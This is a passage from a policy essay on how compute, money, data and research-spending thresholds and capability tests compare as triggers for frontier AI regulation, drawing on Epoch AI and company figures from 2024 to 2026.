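Money already limits most developers, and CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out academic researchers. The leading companies are still increasing their spending quickly. According to Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

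Growth at this rate can't last long. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI estimates the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes.

Suppose the budget for the largest training run stops growing. The run's FLOP total then rises only as computation gets cheaper. If price-performance grows 1.4 times a year, as assumed earlier, the total would be 2.7 times as high after three years, so a FLOP threshold aimed at the frontier would go out of date slowly. A dollar threshold wouldn't go out of date, since one set at a tenth of the largest run's cost would still be a tenth of it three years later. Even a collapse in rents would make little difference to the dollar threshold, because a company with a fixed budget would buy more computation with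 the same money.

This stability applies only to a law aimed at the frontier, because any given dangerous capability still costs less to develop each year. If the leading developers run short of money, the gap between them and their followers could even narrow.

### When ideas or experiments set the pace

Before the final training run, which produces the model it releases, a company runs experiments at various scales to find what works, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI compared spending on final runs with total spending on research compute, including the final runs.

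| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before going public. Epoch AI estimated the cost of their final runs from FLOP totals, and one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax. Without the video models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to 12.2%. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

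Inference takes another large part of a company's compute. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute, they used only about 5% of OpenAI's total. Based on reported projections, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that, across the industry, training, experiments and inference each use about a third of the electricity. That share for training is much larger than OpenAI's figures suggest, though the two estimates may define training differently.

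AI systems now do part of the searching. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown considerably, so agents don't explain all of the increase. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

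OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. If agents produce more ideas than a company can test, its progress depends on how many experiments its chips can run. The agents also use compute. If a thousand researchers each used $600 of agent time a day, roughly OpenAI's median in August, they would use $150 million of it over 250 working days. None of this counts towards a model's compute total under the EU's guidelines.

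Under these conditions, the FLOP total of the final run gives little information about how a company reached its results. Two companies could each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, one after 50 large experiments and the other after 5,000. The second company is more likely to have found a better method, and we could tell the two apart by comparing their total research compute.

Research compute is a much worse guide to companies that follow the leaders, because they can skip many experiments by learning from published methods or a rival's model. Epoch AI suggests that this may explain why MiniMax used a higher share of its compute for final training runs, since Anthropic accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models. But Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Companies with little compute can also innovate. DeepSeek developed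 methods that save a lot of compute, although Epoch AI notes that checking whether a new algorithm works at scale often takes a lot of it.

### Does a capability test work in every case?

The table brings the four cases together. "Research spending" means a company's annual total, including experiments, staff and data.

| Scarce input | Training FLOP | Cost of final run | Research spending | Capability test |
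|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or power | Covers more followers and stops distinguishing the leaders | Covers smaller runs as rents rise | Still finds the largest developers | Detects gains from any source, but costs more to run |
| Data | Misses expert work and some generated environments | Misses them too if only computation counts | Includes them if the law counts data | Detects the result, if testers can write suitable tasks |
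| Money | Goes out of date slowly as chips get cheaper | Stays close to the frontier | Stays close to the frontier | Covers more developers as the ability gets cheaper |
| Ideas or experiments | Leaves out most of the research | Leaves out most of the research | Finds the pioneers, but misses cheap imitators | Detects originals and copies |

A capability test has the best record across the table because it measures what the finished model can do. A revenue trigger also ignores inputs, since a company's sales don't depend directly on whether it improved its model with chips or with data. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a chip shortage can reduce it by limiting how many customers a company can serve.

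Shortages can also affect the capability test itself. Careful elicitation takes a lot of inference, and a limit of $1,000 per task buys half as many tokens if prices double. The same model could then cross the threshold one year and miss it the next. That result is fair if the law is aimed at criminals who pay market prices, but misleading if it is aimed at a government that owns its chips. When data is scarce, testers may also have to compete with developers for the few experts who can write difficult new tasks.

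Restricting a model after a test doesn't remove the inputs that produced it. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. A regulator that restricted a dangerous model would therefore also need to watch what the company trained next with the same chips.

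The larger difficulty is knowing which models to test. Anthropic's framework is meant to cover models capable of causing catastrophe, yet it uses FLOP, revenue and research spending to decide which developers must run the tests. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the companies that spend most on compute, so this screen should catch most new dangers. It is less likely to catch a developer that reproduces those capabilities for less money. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, far below the framework's $1 billion research threshold. By October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking, though its budget had probably grown by then.
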